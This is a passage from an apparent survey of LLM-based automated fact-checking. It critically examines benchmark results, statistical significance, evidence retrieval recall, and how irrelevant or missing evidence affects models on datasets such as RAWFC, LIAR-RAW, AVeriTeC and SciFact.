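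Since all the systems answered the same claims, the fairest test compares two systems only on the claims that one got right and the other got wrong. The sign test gives the probability, or p-value, that a fair coin would split those claims at least as unevenly as the two systems did. HiSS leads CofCED by about seven claims. If HiSS alone was right on 33 claims and CofCED alone on 26, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about four times in ten. In the most favourable case for HiSS, CofCED was never right where HiSS was wrong, so the split is seven to nil and the two-sided p-value is 0.016.

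Zhang and Gao nevertheless mark HiSS's recall and F1 as significantly better than CofCED's on both datasets (p < 0.01). They don't name the test, and they may not have had CofCED's verdicts on individual claims, because they copied its scores from Yang and colleagues instead of running it. On RAWFC, at least, a lead of seven claims is too small to reach p < 0.01 in a two-sided sign test.

In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues compared G-Defense with L-Defense over five random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training, and used a paired t-test on macro F1. The p-values were 0.0003 on RAWFC and 0.00009 on LIAR-RAW. This is convincing evidence that G-Defense reliably beats L-Defense on these test claims across training runs. But every run used the same claims, so the test doesn't show whether the lead would hold on 200 different ones. On RAWFC the lead is about three points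 of macro F1, or seven claims. On LIAR-RAW, G-Defense scored 31.55 on average and the LLaMA 2 version of L-Defense scored 31.40, although the GPT-3.5 version scored a point lower.

Larger gaps are statistically significant. G-Defense got about 27 more RAWFC claims right than CofCED. CofCED was wrong on 98 claims and G-Defense on 71, so they differed in correctness on at most 169 claims. Even at that maximum, the lead would be 27/√169, or 2.1 standard errors, which passes the usual 5% threshold. The progress from the best system of 2022 to the best hybrid of 2026 is therefore real, though most of the individual steps are too small to distinguish from chance. Ablations, in which researchers remove one component to see what it contributes, are also inconclusive when they change RAWFC scores by a point or two.

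LIAR-RAW's larger test set gives tighter estimates. For a system with 30% accuracy, the 95% margin is about 2.5 points. For averaged recall it is about 2.7 points, because the 86 pants-fire claims count as much as the 263 half-true ones. CofCED, HiSS, FactLLaMA, L-Defense and G-Defense all have an averaged recall between 29.6 and 32.2, so they are indistinguishable on this measure. Only RAFTS is clearly above them, and GPT-3.5 with all the reports is clearly below.

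### Small models on X-Fact and CheckThat!

The largest reported lead for a trained model is on X-Fact, a dataset of 31,189 claims in 25 languages with seven labels. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) compared two small trained models with three LLMs of 7 to 12 billion parameters. XLM-R, a trained encoder with 270 million parameters, reached a macro F1 of 57.7% on the main test set, about 41 points above the best LLM result of 16.9%.

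The Qwen 2.5 model that scored 16.9% is also supervised, because the researchers had fine-tuned it on X-Fact's labelled claims. The best score from prompting alone was 14.8%, by Mistral Nemo with seven examples and the evidence. Fine-tuning therefore helped the LLMs very little, whereas Cheung and Lam had more than doubled LLaMA's macro F1 on RAWFC with the same technique, LoRA. A program that always answered "false" would score about 8% if the test set has the same mix of labels as the training set.

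Shcharbakova and colleagues found that the LLMs had trouble using the evidence and strongly favoured the most common labels. Language coverage may also have contributed, since XLM-R's training text covers 100 languages, while Llama 3.1 supports eight, Mistral Nemo eleven and Qwen 2.5 twenty-nine. However, the LLMs' scores are so low that there may have been a problem with how the researchers trained or prompted them, and it would be risky to generalise from this result to larger models or to English.

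XLM-R also kept most of its advantage on unfamiliar material. It scored 47.6% on claims from fact-checking sites absent from its training data and 43.2% on claims in twelve new languages, where no LLM exceeded about 16%. XLM-R still lost ten to fifteen points, but it did better than Pan and colleagues' results suggested.

The number of labels may also matter. Shcharbakova and colleagues cite an earlier study of LIAR by Pelrine and others, in which GPT-4 beat BERT-type models at choosing between two labels but did worse than the encoder DeBERTa on a finer scale. That would make sense if training mostly teaches a model where fact-checkers draw the line between neighbouring ratings.

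CheckThat! is a yearly competition in automated fact-checking. One of its 2025 tasks was to label claims about quantities and dates as true, false or conflicting, using documents from a search. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) compared three approaches to that task on English claims. The results are useful because the same LLM, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was tested with and without further training.

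| Model | Evidence | Validation macro F1 | Test macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama | top three sentences (by shared words) | 0.453 | 0.41 |
| Prompted Llama | full document | 0.609 | 0.40 |
| Trained RoBERTa | top three sentences (by shared words) | 0.590 | 0.35 |
| Trained Llama | top three sentences (by shared words) | 0.642 | 0.43 |
| Trained Llama | full document | 0.945 | 0.42 |

On the test set, the trained and prompted versions of Llama are only two or three points apart, and the prompted one beats the small trained encoder. On the validation set, the trained Llama scored more than 30 points above the prompted one. Anik and colleagues used a random tenth of their labelled data for validation, so those claims closely resembled the training claims. (The 0.945 is also suspect, because the F1 scores they list for the three labels average 0.884.) The test set must have been harder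 or different, since the prompted Llama lost about 20 points on full documents even though it had no training to overfit. But the trained Llama lost more than 50. These results come from a single team's entry, so they are weak evidence of how the best systems in the competition did.

### Frontier models on ClearFacts and AVeriTeC

The results change when the prompted models are much larger. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can decide if a supplied document supports a statement, so there is no search and only two labels. It drew 1,749 examples from fourteen existing datasets and compared twelve LLMs with MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it on about 35,000 examples for this kind of task.

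MiniCheck, which was trained for fact verification, scored 81.2% macro F1, well above the 67.2% of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that was given only instructions. OpenAI's o1, with nine examples in its prompt, scored 88.7%. Examples in the prompt helped all but one of the LLMs, and Seo and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons had mostly left them out.

MiniCheck's deficit was largest on multi-hop claims, which require combining several facts, and on other claims that need complex reasoning:

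| Source of the examples | o1 with nine examples | MiniCheck 7B | ClearCheck 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (eleven datasets) | 85.4 | 82.0 | 81.1 |
| SciFact | 93.2 | 89.8 | 87.5 |
| HoVer, multi-hop claims about Wikipedia | 85.3 | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| CoverBench, including tables and structured data | 75.1 | 59.3 | 66.0 |

Seo and colleagues tried to close the gap with ClearCheck, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on a standard dataset plus about 25,000 multi-hop examples that a large LLM wrote from linked Wikipedia pages. It scored more than five points higher on HoVer and more than seven points higher on CoverBench than the same model trained without those examples. The weakness of small trained models was therefore partly due to a lack of suitable training data, though o1 still scored higher on all four groups.

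These scores are for ClearFacts, Seo and colleagues' corrected version of the collection. Of the 1,749 examples, they corrected 117 that they judged mislabelled and removed another 159 that they judged ambiguous. After these changes, MiniCheck fell from second, ahead of o1, to fifth among the nine models they compared.

The way Seo and colleagues found the errors favours LLMs, however. They inspected an example only if at least one of four LLMs had disagreed with its label and three LLM judges had then approved the reasoning. Human annotators made the final decisions, and the ranking excluded those four LLMs. But a wrong label that all four agreed with would have stayed in the data, and other LLMs probably judge claims similarly. This may partly explain MiniCheck's fall in the ranking, although the gap on multi-hop claims seems too large for it to be the whole explanation.

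The AVeriTeC shared task, a 2024 competition, comes closer to real fact-checking. Its claims come from fifty organisations, and a system has to find its own evidence among about a thousand web pages per claim. Those pages always include the ones the annotators used, so the search is easier than on the open web. The four labels are supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The main score credits a verdict only if the system's questions and answers match the annotators' well enough.

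InFact, which Rothermel, Braun and colleagues (*INFACT*, 2024) built from GPT-4o without fine-tuning, ranked first among 21 teams. It scored 63%, compared with 57% for the runner-up and 11% for the organisers' baseline. On the 500 development claims, its accuracy fell from 72.4% with GPT-4o to 61.8% with Llama 3 70B and 60.2% with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, close to the 61% that always answering "refuted" would have given.

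Rothermel and colleagues also publish InFact's confusion matrix for those 500 claims, from which one can calculate a macro F1 of 52% for GPT-4o. The system did well on refuted claims (F1 of 83%) and reasonably on supported ones (71%), but it correctly labeled only 8 of the 35 "not enough information" claims and 10 of the 38 conflicting ones. Although it was a winning system, it struggled most with the labels between true and false, as FactLLaMA did on LIAR-RAW.

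Some of those failures may be the annotators' errors rather than InFact's. Rothermel and colleagues reviewed twenty of them and concluded that in more than half, the official label was debatable or InFact's answer was also valid. Only six were clearly the system's fault. In one case, the dataset labels as supported a claim that Nate McMurray voted to raise taxes as town supervisor of Grand Island, Nebraska, but he held that office in Grand Island, New York. The reviewers were judging their own system, and twenty cases is a small sample, but Seo and colleagues' findings make it plausible that label errors lower the scores of the best systems.

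## Searching for evidence and the cost of missing it

InFact searched a set of about a thousand pages that always included the ones the annotators had used, but a system checking a new claim has no guarantee that the evidence it needs is among the pages it searches. If it misses the decisive page, it has to guess, rely on what the model learned in training, or answer that it can't tell. Researchers often blame this search step, called retrieval, for LLMs' poor results on real claims, and several experiments have measured how much missed evidence hurts performance.

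### From a claim to a few passages

The simplest search query is the claim itself, which Cheung and Lam sent to Google for FactLLaMA. A claim with several parts often needs more than one query, because no single page covers all of them. Some systems therefore prompt an LLM to write questions. For the Trump ad, these might be "When did Trump say he loves war?" and "Which country did Trump say might need nukes?" *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes two such systems, FacTool and Factcheck-GPT, which write all their questions before searching, so they can't use the results of one search to improve the next question.

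The system then searches the live web, a fixed collection of documents, or a copy of Wikipedia. The live web is most likely to cover a recent claim, but its results change from day to day and often include the rumour itself. A fixed collection stays the same, so researchers can compare systems fairly, but it contains nothing newer than the day it was assembled. Wikipedia is more reliable than most of the web but has little on what a politician said last week.

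Older search methods rank documents by the words they share with the query. TF-IDF gives a shared word more weight if it occurs often in the document and rarely in the rest of the collection. BM25 refines this idea, and its score for a document d and a query q is

BM25(d, q) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length of d / average length))

The sum runs over the words t in the query, f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and IDF(t) is larger for rarer words. With the usual settings, k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, a word that occurs ten times in a document of average length counts only 2.2 times as much as a word that occurs once. Long documents match more words by chance, so a single occurrence in a document twice the average length counts 0.69 times as much as in one of average length.

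Newer methods compare meanings. An encoder turns the claim and every document into vectors, called embeddings, and the system ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the claim's. BM25 treats "inhibits" and "suppresses" as unrelated words, but their embeddings are similar. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the best candidates after reading each one together with the claim.

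After ranking, the system passes only the top k results to the model that gives the verdict, often between three and twenty. The usual measure of the search is recall at k, the share of the gold evidence that made it into those results:

recall@k = gold documents among the top k / all gold documents

For the Trump claim, the gold evidence would be the Iowa speech and the Fox News interview. If the top five results include the speech but not the interview, recall@5 is 50%. Recall doesn't depend on the other four results, so a system can raise it just by passing on more pages.

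Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, measured recall on SciFact, AVeriTeC and two climate datasets. ClimateFEVER pairs real-world climate claims with Wikipedia passages, and ClimateCheck pairs social media posts about the climate with abstracts of research papers. The table compares TF-IDF with AIC CTU, which searches by embeddings and won the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that a claim and its gold evidence share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

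| Dataset | Documents to search | Word overlap | TF-IDF, recall@5 | TF-IDF, recall@20 | AIC CTU, recall@5 | AIC CTU, recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5,183 | 0.087 | 22% | 81% | 73% | 75% |
| ClimateFEVER | 5,240 | 0.122 | 14% | 34% | 24% | 35% |
| AVeriTeC | 32,818 | 0.093 | 13% | 13% | 7% | 8% |
| ClimateCheck | 394,269 | 0.047 | 8% | 21% | 10% | 12% |

Outside SciFact, both methods miss at least about two thirds of the gold evidence, even when twenty results are kept. The number of results kept matters a great deal on SciFact, where TF-IDF finds most of the right abstracts but ranks them between sixth and twentieth.

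The AVeriTeC figures are less trustworthy. Usmanova and colleagues scored retrieval on that dataset by how closely the retrieved text resembled the annotators' questions and answers, and TF-IDF's recall is identical at five, ten and twenty results. They explain that the typical AVeriTeC claim has only one gold document, so a search that has already found it can't improve. But TF-IDF had missed 87% of the gold evidence at five results, so it could still have improved. It seems more likely that the search returned no more than five usable documents, or that something went wrong in the scoring.

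### Why searches miss

The most obvious reason for the low recall is that the claim and the evidence use different words. One ClimateCheck post reads "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis", and research abstracts aren't written like that. Word overlap between claims and abstracts is about half as large in ClimateCheck as in SciFact, and the two can be compared because both use abstracts of 200 to 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). ClimateCheck's collection is also 76 times bigger, so each search has far more wrong abstracts that could be mistaken for the right one. Both differences probably contribute to the low recall.

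Embeddings help when claims are worded in different ways. *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking* (2024) compared how well search methods found the fact-checking article about a claim when the same claim was written neutrally, as a social media post and in emotional language. With neutral wording, every method ranked the right article first more than 90% of the time. The noisier wordings hurt word matching the most and embeddings less. However, finding an article about the same claim is much easier than finding evidence to check it, and on AVeriTeC's web pages TF-IDF had higher recall than embeddings.

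Evidence may also be spread over several documents. A ClimateFEVER claim typically needs two to five Wikipedia passages. For instance, a system has to combine two passages to support the claim that the Arctic is warming twice as fast as the global average. If a search finds each passage independently 34% of the time, which is TF-IDF's recall at twenty, it will find both of two passages 12% of the time and all of three 4% of the time.

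Partial evidence can be worse than none. One true claim in AVeriTeC is that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search returned a page about a different arm of the trial, where the reduction was 70%, and the system labelled the claim as refuted.

Some claims are too new or too obscure for anyone to have documented. Fact-checkers found no statistics comparable to a claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate, and refuted it because it relied on a decade-old report by USAID, the American aid agency.

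### Counter-evidence that does not exist yet

A further problem is that evidence against a false claim may not exist until fact-checkers produce it, as Max Glockner, Yufang Hou and Iryna Gurevych argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*. Their main example is a claim that making the COVID-19 vaccine could kill half a million sharks. Reputable sources would probably have reported this if it were true, but nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. No page contradicted the claim until fact-checkers traced it to an assumption that the vaccines would use squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and showed that the assumption was wrong.

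To find out how common this is, they took 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and read how the fact-checkers had refuted each one. They set aside 25 that depended on things like manipulated images or scam websites.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| With evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 |
| By showing that the claimant's source or reasoning does not support it | 35 |
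| By showing that the claimant's source is not credible, such as satire | 14 |
| By finding no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| With expert statements alone | 1 |

In 49 of the 75 cases, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. One claim was that a protest in Holland was against COVID-19 measures, when it was about gas extraction. A news story about the gas protest doesn't contradict the claim unless the reader knows that both describe the same event. A system that has only the claim's text can't establish this, even with better ranking.

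The 20 directly contradicted claims aren't all easy to refute either. One was that illegal immigration was on nobody's mind until Trump raised it when he announced his candidacy. To refute this with direct evidence, a system would have to find the date of the announcement and compare how often people mentioned the subject before and after it.

Glockner and colleagues also examined 100 false claims from MultiFC, a large dataset whose evidence comes from Google searches. They chose claims for which an automatic filter had found no published fact-check in the search results. Only 15 of the claims had original evidence against any part of them, while 40 had supporting evidence, which was itself misinformation in 35 cases.

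These samples are small, and a claim can fit more than one category in the table, although two of the researchers agreed on nine out of ten claims in a pilot. The problem also applies mainly to false claims. More than half of LIAR-RAW's test claims are half-true or better, and a true claim usually has some supporting evidence. But a prompted LLM that finds nothing against a false claim may reasonably conclude that the evidence is insufficient, and LIAR has no label for insufficient evidence. A trained model can learn that a lack of support usually means "false".

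### What gold evidence adds

Usmanova and colleagues tested nine systems on the four datasets to see how much of their error comes from the search. One guesses at random. Four are classifiers trained on each dataset's labelled claims. Two of these weigh the words in the claim, and the other two are the encoders DistilRoBERTa and Longformer. Two more systems are prompted Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which the researchers ran with and without evidence found by BM25. The last two are AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, the runner-up in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, which do their own searches. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

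| System | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 27.9 | 33.4 | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Trained on words (TF-IDF) | none | 55.2 | 42.7 | 60.2 | 39.6 |
| Trained on words (BM25) | none | 54.8 | 45.7 | 57.5 | 44.5 |
| Trained DistilRoBERTa | none | 56.2 | 45.6 | 61.7 | 43.0 |
| Trained Longformer | none | 57.5 | 46.1 | 61.8 | 44.1 |
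| Llama 8B | none | 31.0 | 46.0 | 52.6 | 39.0 |
| Llama 8B | BM25 | 52.6 | 46.3 | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| Llama 8B | gold (estimate) | 69 | 65 | 42 | 63 |
| Llama 70B | none | 64.0 | 47.0 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 70B | BM25 | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| Llama 70B | gold (estimate) | 85 | 65 | 50 | 66 |
| SANCTUARY | own search | 70.9 | 70.2 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| AIC CTU | own search | 60.6 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 45.2 |

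Usmanova and colleagues report the effect of gold evidence only as a gain of 14 to 22 points over retrieved evidence. The gold rows are the BM25 rows plus that gain. They are approximate because the researchers measured the gain against evidence found by TF-IDF.

The effect of retrieved evidence varies widely. It helped both Llama models on AVeriTeC, made almost no difference on SciFact, and lowered accuracy on ClimateCheck by 24 points for the small model and 19 for the large one. Llama 70B improved by 20 points on ClimateFEVER, partly because it did so badly without evidence, labelling more than 85% of the claims as refuted when fewer than 20% were.

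On ClimateCheck, a simple classifier trained on word counts beat both competition systems by more than 20 points. But all four trained classifiers take only the claim as input, so their lead means that the wording of a ClimateCheck post predicts its label fairly well and that poor evidence hurt the other systems' performance. It doesn't show how well a trained model would use the same evidence, which Usmanova and colleagues didn't test.

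They conclude from the gains with gold evidence that retrieval is the main bottleneck, and that better search would help more than a better model. This looks right for SciFact and ClimateFEVER, where moving from Llama 8B to 70B with BM25 evidence added about one point on each dataset, while gold evidence added 18 to 22. But on AVeriTeC the larger model added 18 points, slightly more than gold evidence did for either model. AVeriTeC's gold evidence also gives a model more than a perfect search would, because it consists of questions and answers that annotators wrote after reading the sources. Not all of the gain from it can therefore be credited to better search.

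ClimateCheck is the clearest exception. Even with gold evidence, the Llama models would score about 42% and 50%, below the 53% and 54% they got from the claim alone. Finding the right abstract doesn't seem to be enough when a model can't connect it to an informal post.

Recall is also a poor predictor of which system gives more accurate verdicts. AIC CTU found 73% of SciFact's gold evidence in its top five results and SANCTUARY found 65%, but SANCTUARY's accuracy was almost 14 points higher. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the labels rather than the systems. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models inspect 40 of these errors, and both marked 38% as annotation mistakes or debatable cases.

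### Claude Opus 4.8 with good, bad and no evidence

In a small additional experiment, Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, the same prompt with no evidence, with three passages found by TF-IDF, and with gold evidence. They also tried a version that could search a second time. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
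|---|---|---|
| None | 51 right (81.0%) | 38 right (69.1%) |
| One TF-IDF search | 24 right (38.1%) | 33 right (60.0%) |
| Up to two searches | 30 right (47.6%) | 31 right (56.4%) |
| Gold | 55 right (87.3%) | 39 right (70.9%) |

Usmanova and colleagues report a 49-point gap on AVeriTeC between a model's scores with retrieved evidence and with gold evidence. They argue that the gap must come from retrieval rather than reasoning, since the model is the same in both cases.

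That doesn't follow, because a model can reason well from good evidence and badly from poor evidence. The 49-point gap between gold evidence and retrieved passages is 31 claims, and gold evidence beat no evidence by only four. Even if gold evidence corrected four claims and spoiled none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. On ClimateCheck the difference is a single claim. Opus lost the other 27 of the 31 claims, on balance, when it received the retrieved passages. A careful reader given three irrelevant pages would ignore them and do about as well as with none.

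The loss of 27 claims is far too large to be chance, but the prompt may explain part of it. The prompts that Usmanova and colleagues used for Llama define every label by the evidence. "Refutes" means that the evidence directly contradicts the claim, and "Not Enough Information" means that the evidence is insufficient to decide. The paper doesn't include the Opus prompt, but if it was similar, a model that followed it would answer "not enough information" whenever the passages were irrelevant, even if it could have identified the claim as false without them. The benchmark would count that as an error. The paper also doesn't report the label counts for each condition, which would show whether this happened.

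The Llama results also suggest that this setup was unusual. Llama 70B, an older and presumably weaker model, scored 70.8% on AVeriTeC with evidence from a similar word-matching search, and that evidence improved its score. It was tested on a larger set of claims, but the different sample is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

The 81% that Opus scored without evidence also needs caution, because AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks that may have been in its training data. The model would know less about a claim made yesterday, so good evidence should improve its score by more than four claims in 63. The experiment shows that bad evidence can greatly reduce a strong model's accuracy, but it gives weaker support to the idea that better search would raise that accuracy far above what the model achieves alone.

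### PubMed as the wrong place to look

*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) compares the same three conditions on health claims and reaches a more detailed answer. It uses 1,752 test claims from five datasets, including SciFact and the public-health set PubHealth, each labelled as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. For each claim, Deka and Singh wrote a query for PubMed, the main database of biomedical abstracts, then reranked and saved the results so that every model read the same abstracts.

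The search returned results for 87% of the claims. However, for claims whose original source was a known PubMed article, recall@1 was 20.5% and recall@10 was 22.4%. The right article was usually either ranked first or missing from the top ten, so a longer list would have helped very little.

| Evidence | Trained biomedical encoders, macro F1 | Prompted LLMs, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.331 |
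| Retrieved from PubMed | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| Gold | 0.692 | 0.648 |

The LLMs in this table output only a label. Without evidence they did no better than random guessing among three labels, and gold evidence almost doubled their score. The effect was much larger than for Opus on AVeriTeC, probably because these models had less stored knowledge about the claims. The trained encoders were 22 points ahead of the LLMs without evidence but only 4 points ahead with gold evidence.

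The gold scores may overstate how well these systems would do on new claims. For about a third of the test claims, the evidence text also appears elsewhere in the dataset, which could help a trained model. For some public-health claims, the right evidence may be a fact-checker's explanation, which no search could find for a new claim.

To measure how useful retrieved evidence is, Deka and Singh look at the probability that a model gives to the correct label. For each claim where gold evidence raises that probability, they calculate the share of the rise that retrieved evidence recovers:

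share recovered = (p with retrieved − p with claim only) / (p with gold − p with claim only)

If a model gives the correct label a probability of 40% with no evidence, 80% with gold evidence and 50% with retrieved evidence, the search has recovered a quarter of the benefit of gold evidence. If the retrieved evidence lowers the probability to 30%, the value is minus a quarter. The final score is the average of these values, each limited to between −1 and 1. It was between −0.11 and −0.20 for the three encoders tested, so on the claims where evidence mattered, the retrieved abstracts on average pushed the model away from the right answer.

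The share recovered differed greatly between the sources of claims that make up the average. It was 0.68 on PubMedQA, whose claims come from PubMed abstracts, and 0.44 on SciFact, but −0.38 on PubHealth, which supplies more than half of the test claims. Many PubHealth claims concern news or policy, and an authoritative medical abstract on the same subject doesn't show whether they are true. Retrieval helped on SciFact even though the search never returned the listed source article. Perhaps other abstracts reported the same finding, or the two databases' identifiers didn't match.

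Deka and Singh then calculated what would happen if a system searched PubMed only for the sources where it had helped. Compared with never searching, macro F1 rose from 0.547 to 0.567 for the encoders and from 0.331 to 0.381 for the LLMs. These gains are modest and probably overstated, since the researchers chose the sources using results on the same test claims. A real system would have to predict from the claim whether searching PubMed would help.

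### Searching again when the model is unsure

FIRE, built by Xie and colleagues, lets the model decide when it has enough evidence. The model starts with only the claim. If it is confident, it gives a verdict. Otherwise it writes a search query, adds the results to its evidence and decides again, up to a fixed number of searches. To stop the model from repeating itself, FIRE ends the search when two consecutive queries or sets of results are nearly identical. HiSS also triggers a search when the model reports low confidence, but it does so for each question about the claim.

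FIRE's main benefit is its lower cost. Xie and colleagues tested it on 559 statements that mostly needed general knowledge. With GPT-4o mini, checking all of them cost about 34 cents, and FIRE cut LLM costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5 compared with other frameworks. It was about as accurate as the best of them. Searching did not always improve the verdicts. When they blocked GPT-4o from searching, its F1 on false statements fell from 0.68 to 0.57 on one dataset but rose slightly on the other two. Forcing GPT-4o mini to search at least twice doubled the search cost on a fourth dataset and made the verdicts slightly worse.

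Xie and colleagues also examined 135 of FIRE's errors, which gives another estimate of how often search caused errors. Missing or inaccurate external evidence explained 30 of them, less than a quarter. Faulty claims or labels in the datasets accounted for 44, and reasoning errors for 26. The statements were simpler than political claims, so the share caused by poor evidence could well be higher on LIAR or RAWFC.

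Usmanova and colleagues' two-search version of Opus follows the same idea. It raised accuracy on AVeriTeC from 38.1% to 47.6%, or six claims, but lowered it on ClimateCheck by two claims. The second search supplied eight passages and the single search three, so part of the AVeriTeC gain may come from reading more text. The model's confidence was a poor guide to when a second search was needed. It asked for one on only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims and got 33 wrong, so at least 17 of its errors were on claims it searched only once. If it treated "not enough information" as a confident verdict, it would have had no reason to search again.

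### Training the search on the verdict

Instead of relying on the model's confidence, researchers can train the search itself. A search engine normally learns to find text on the same subject as the query, which isn't the same as text that settles a claim. *From Relevance to Utility* (2023) describes a retriever that learns from the model that gives the verdict. It first picks candidate sentences in the ordinary way and then trains a second selector, built on BERT, to minimise

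total loss = α × classification loss + β × utility divergence

The classification loss penalises choosing sentences that aren't gold evidence. The utility divergence grows when the verdict model does worse with the chosen sentences than with the gold ones. Choosing a sentence that is on topic but doesn't help the verdict therefore does little to reduce the selector's loss.

This is harder when the verdict comes from a commercial LLM, because outsiders can't adjust its weights or trace how an input affected its output. Zhang and Gao's *Reinforcement Retrieval Leveraging Fine-grained Feedback* (2024) addresses this case for news claims by using the LLM's feedback on retrieved documents as a reward to train the retriever through reinforcement learning. The LLM stays unchanged, so this method would also work with a model that researchers can reach only through a paid service.

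*Veri-R1* trains the search and the verdict together. A small LLM writes a plan, searches a fixed collection up to three times, reasons after each search, and finally outputs a label and a list of the passages that support it. The reward for each attempt is

reward = 2 × (label correct) × validity + evidence overlap + format

Evidence overlap is the number of passages that the model's list and the gold list share, divided by the number that appear in either list. Format is 1 if the output follows the required layout. Validity stops the model from earning points for a lucky guess. It is 1 if the model cited all the gold evidence, 0.5 if it cited more than half, and 0 otherwise. Claims labelled "not enough info" always get a validity of 1.

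Suppose a claim needs two passages, and the model gives the right label but cites one of them and one irrelevant passage. Validity is 0, since one of two isn't more than half, and the overlap is one passage out of three. The reward is 0 + 0.33 + 1 = 1.33, compared with 4 for the right label and exactly the right passages.

The next table shows results for Qwen2.5, a three-billion-parameter model, before and after this training. All figures are percentages of claims.

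| Dataset | Label right | Label right and all gold evidence cited | Label right and only gold evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 49.6 → 61.2 | 24.2 → 36.3 | 16.9 → 28.9 |
| EX-FEVER | 42.7 → 61.1 | 19.9 → 32.5 | 17.6 → 31.7 |
| FEVER | 62.8 → 69.6 | 47.2 → 55.9 | 19.0 → 49.1 |
| SciFact | 54.4 → 63.4 | 37.3 → 43.2 | 22.8 → 38.8 |
| HoVer | 62.3 → 63.7 | 50.5 → 55.1 | 46.3 → 53.7 |

The model was trained on claims from FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, and its labels improved most on those two datasets. On the three datasets it hadn't seen, label accuracy rose by 1 to 9 points. The largest gain in the table, 30 points on FEVER, came mostly from leaving out irrelevant passages. Before training, the model already gave the right label and cited all the gold evidence for 47% of FEVER claims, but it usually cited irrelevant passages too. Training made its answers easier to check but improved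 its labels much less. Ordinary supervised training on reasoning written by GPT-4o brought almost no improvement on any of the five datasets.

The conditions were also easier than in real fact-checking. *Veri-R1* used GPT-4o to filter the training data and kept only claims that GPT-4o had labelled correctly with exactly the right evidence, about 70% of the total. The document collection was fixed, and the model wasn't tested on LIAR or RAWFC. Training it on those claims would require a different reward, because neither RAWFC nor LIAR-RAW has the gold evidence that *Veri-R1* uses to calculate validity and overlap.

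## Reading evidence that is irrelevant, contradictory or too long

After a search, the documents go into the prompt and the model has to work out which of them matter. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave better verdicts with no reports than with every report in the dataset. Adding the reports lowered its macro F1 by about five points on RAWFC and three on LIAR-RAW. This drop has several possible explanations, which call for different fixes.

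### Why more reports could make GPT-3.5 worse

Macro F1 fell by about an eighth on both datasets, and averaged recall fell by 3.6 points on RAWFC and 3.8 on LIAR-RAW. The length of the evidence may explain the drop, since a model may lose track of the few sentences that matter among a hundred or more. But if length were the main cause, scores should have fallen more on RAWFC, whose claims come with more text.

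The evidence is also noisy. According to labels that Yang and colleagues derived from fact-checkers' articles, only about one sentence in eight is useful in RAWFC and one in sixteen in LIAR-RAW.

Wang and colleagues suspect bias because more reports often repeat a rumour than refute it. Their example is a false claim about salt and cancer from the Chinese site Weibo. Two reports briefly discuss the risk, a third only repeats the claim, and the fourth refutes it in detail. A model that relied on the number of reports would classify the claim as true.

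The model may also have interpreted the reports correctly but chosen the wrong label. For the claim about N95 masks that CofCED got wrong, GPT-3.5 wrote that the reports didn't blame only the Obama administration and that the next administration had also failed to refill the stockpile. That is close to Snopes's reasoning for rating the claim half true, but GPT-3.5 labelled it false.

Two other measurements suggest that labelling was part of the problem. On LIAR-RAW, GPT-3.5's labels were an average of 1.39 steps from the right ones on the six-step scale, with or without the reports. The volunteers who had rated CofCED's explanations gave GPT-3.5's explanations 3.4 out of 5 for soundness when it had read the reports, compared with 2.8 when it had only the claim.

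These reports were long, noisy and one-sided, so the GPT-3.5 result doesn't show how much each property contributed to it. Other experiments have varied them one at a time.

### Irrelevant and false passages

Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, compared ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) with the 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5. Both received only prompts. The claims came from FEVER and from FM2, a dataset built from a game in which players write claims to fool each other. Each passage of evidence was about 100 words of Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

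| Evidence in the prompt | FLAN-T5, FEVER | ChatGPT, FEVER | FLAN-T5, FM2 | ChatGPT, FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 82.0 | 59.5 | 66.7 |
| Gold passage | 93.3 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 88.5 |
| Ten random passages | 64.8 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 55.9 |
| Gold passage among random ones (ten in all) | 92.6 | 91.5 | 85.8 | 83.5 |
| One false sentence | 9.4 | 24.0 | 3.4 | 28.2 |
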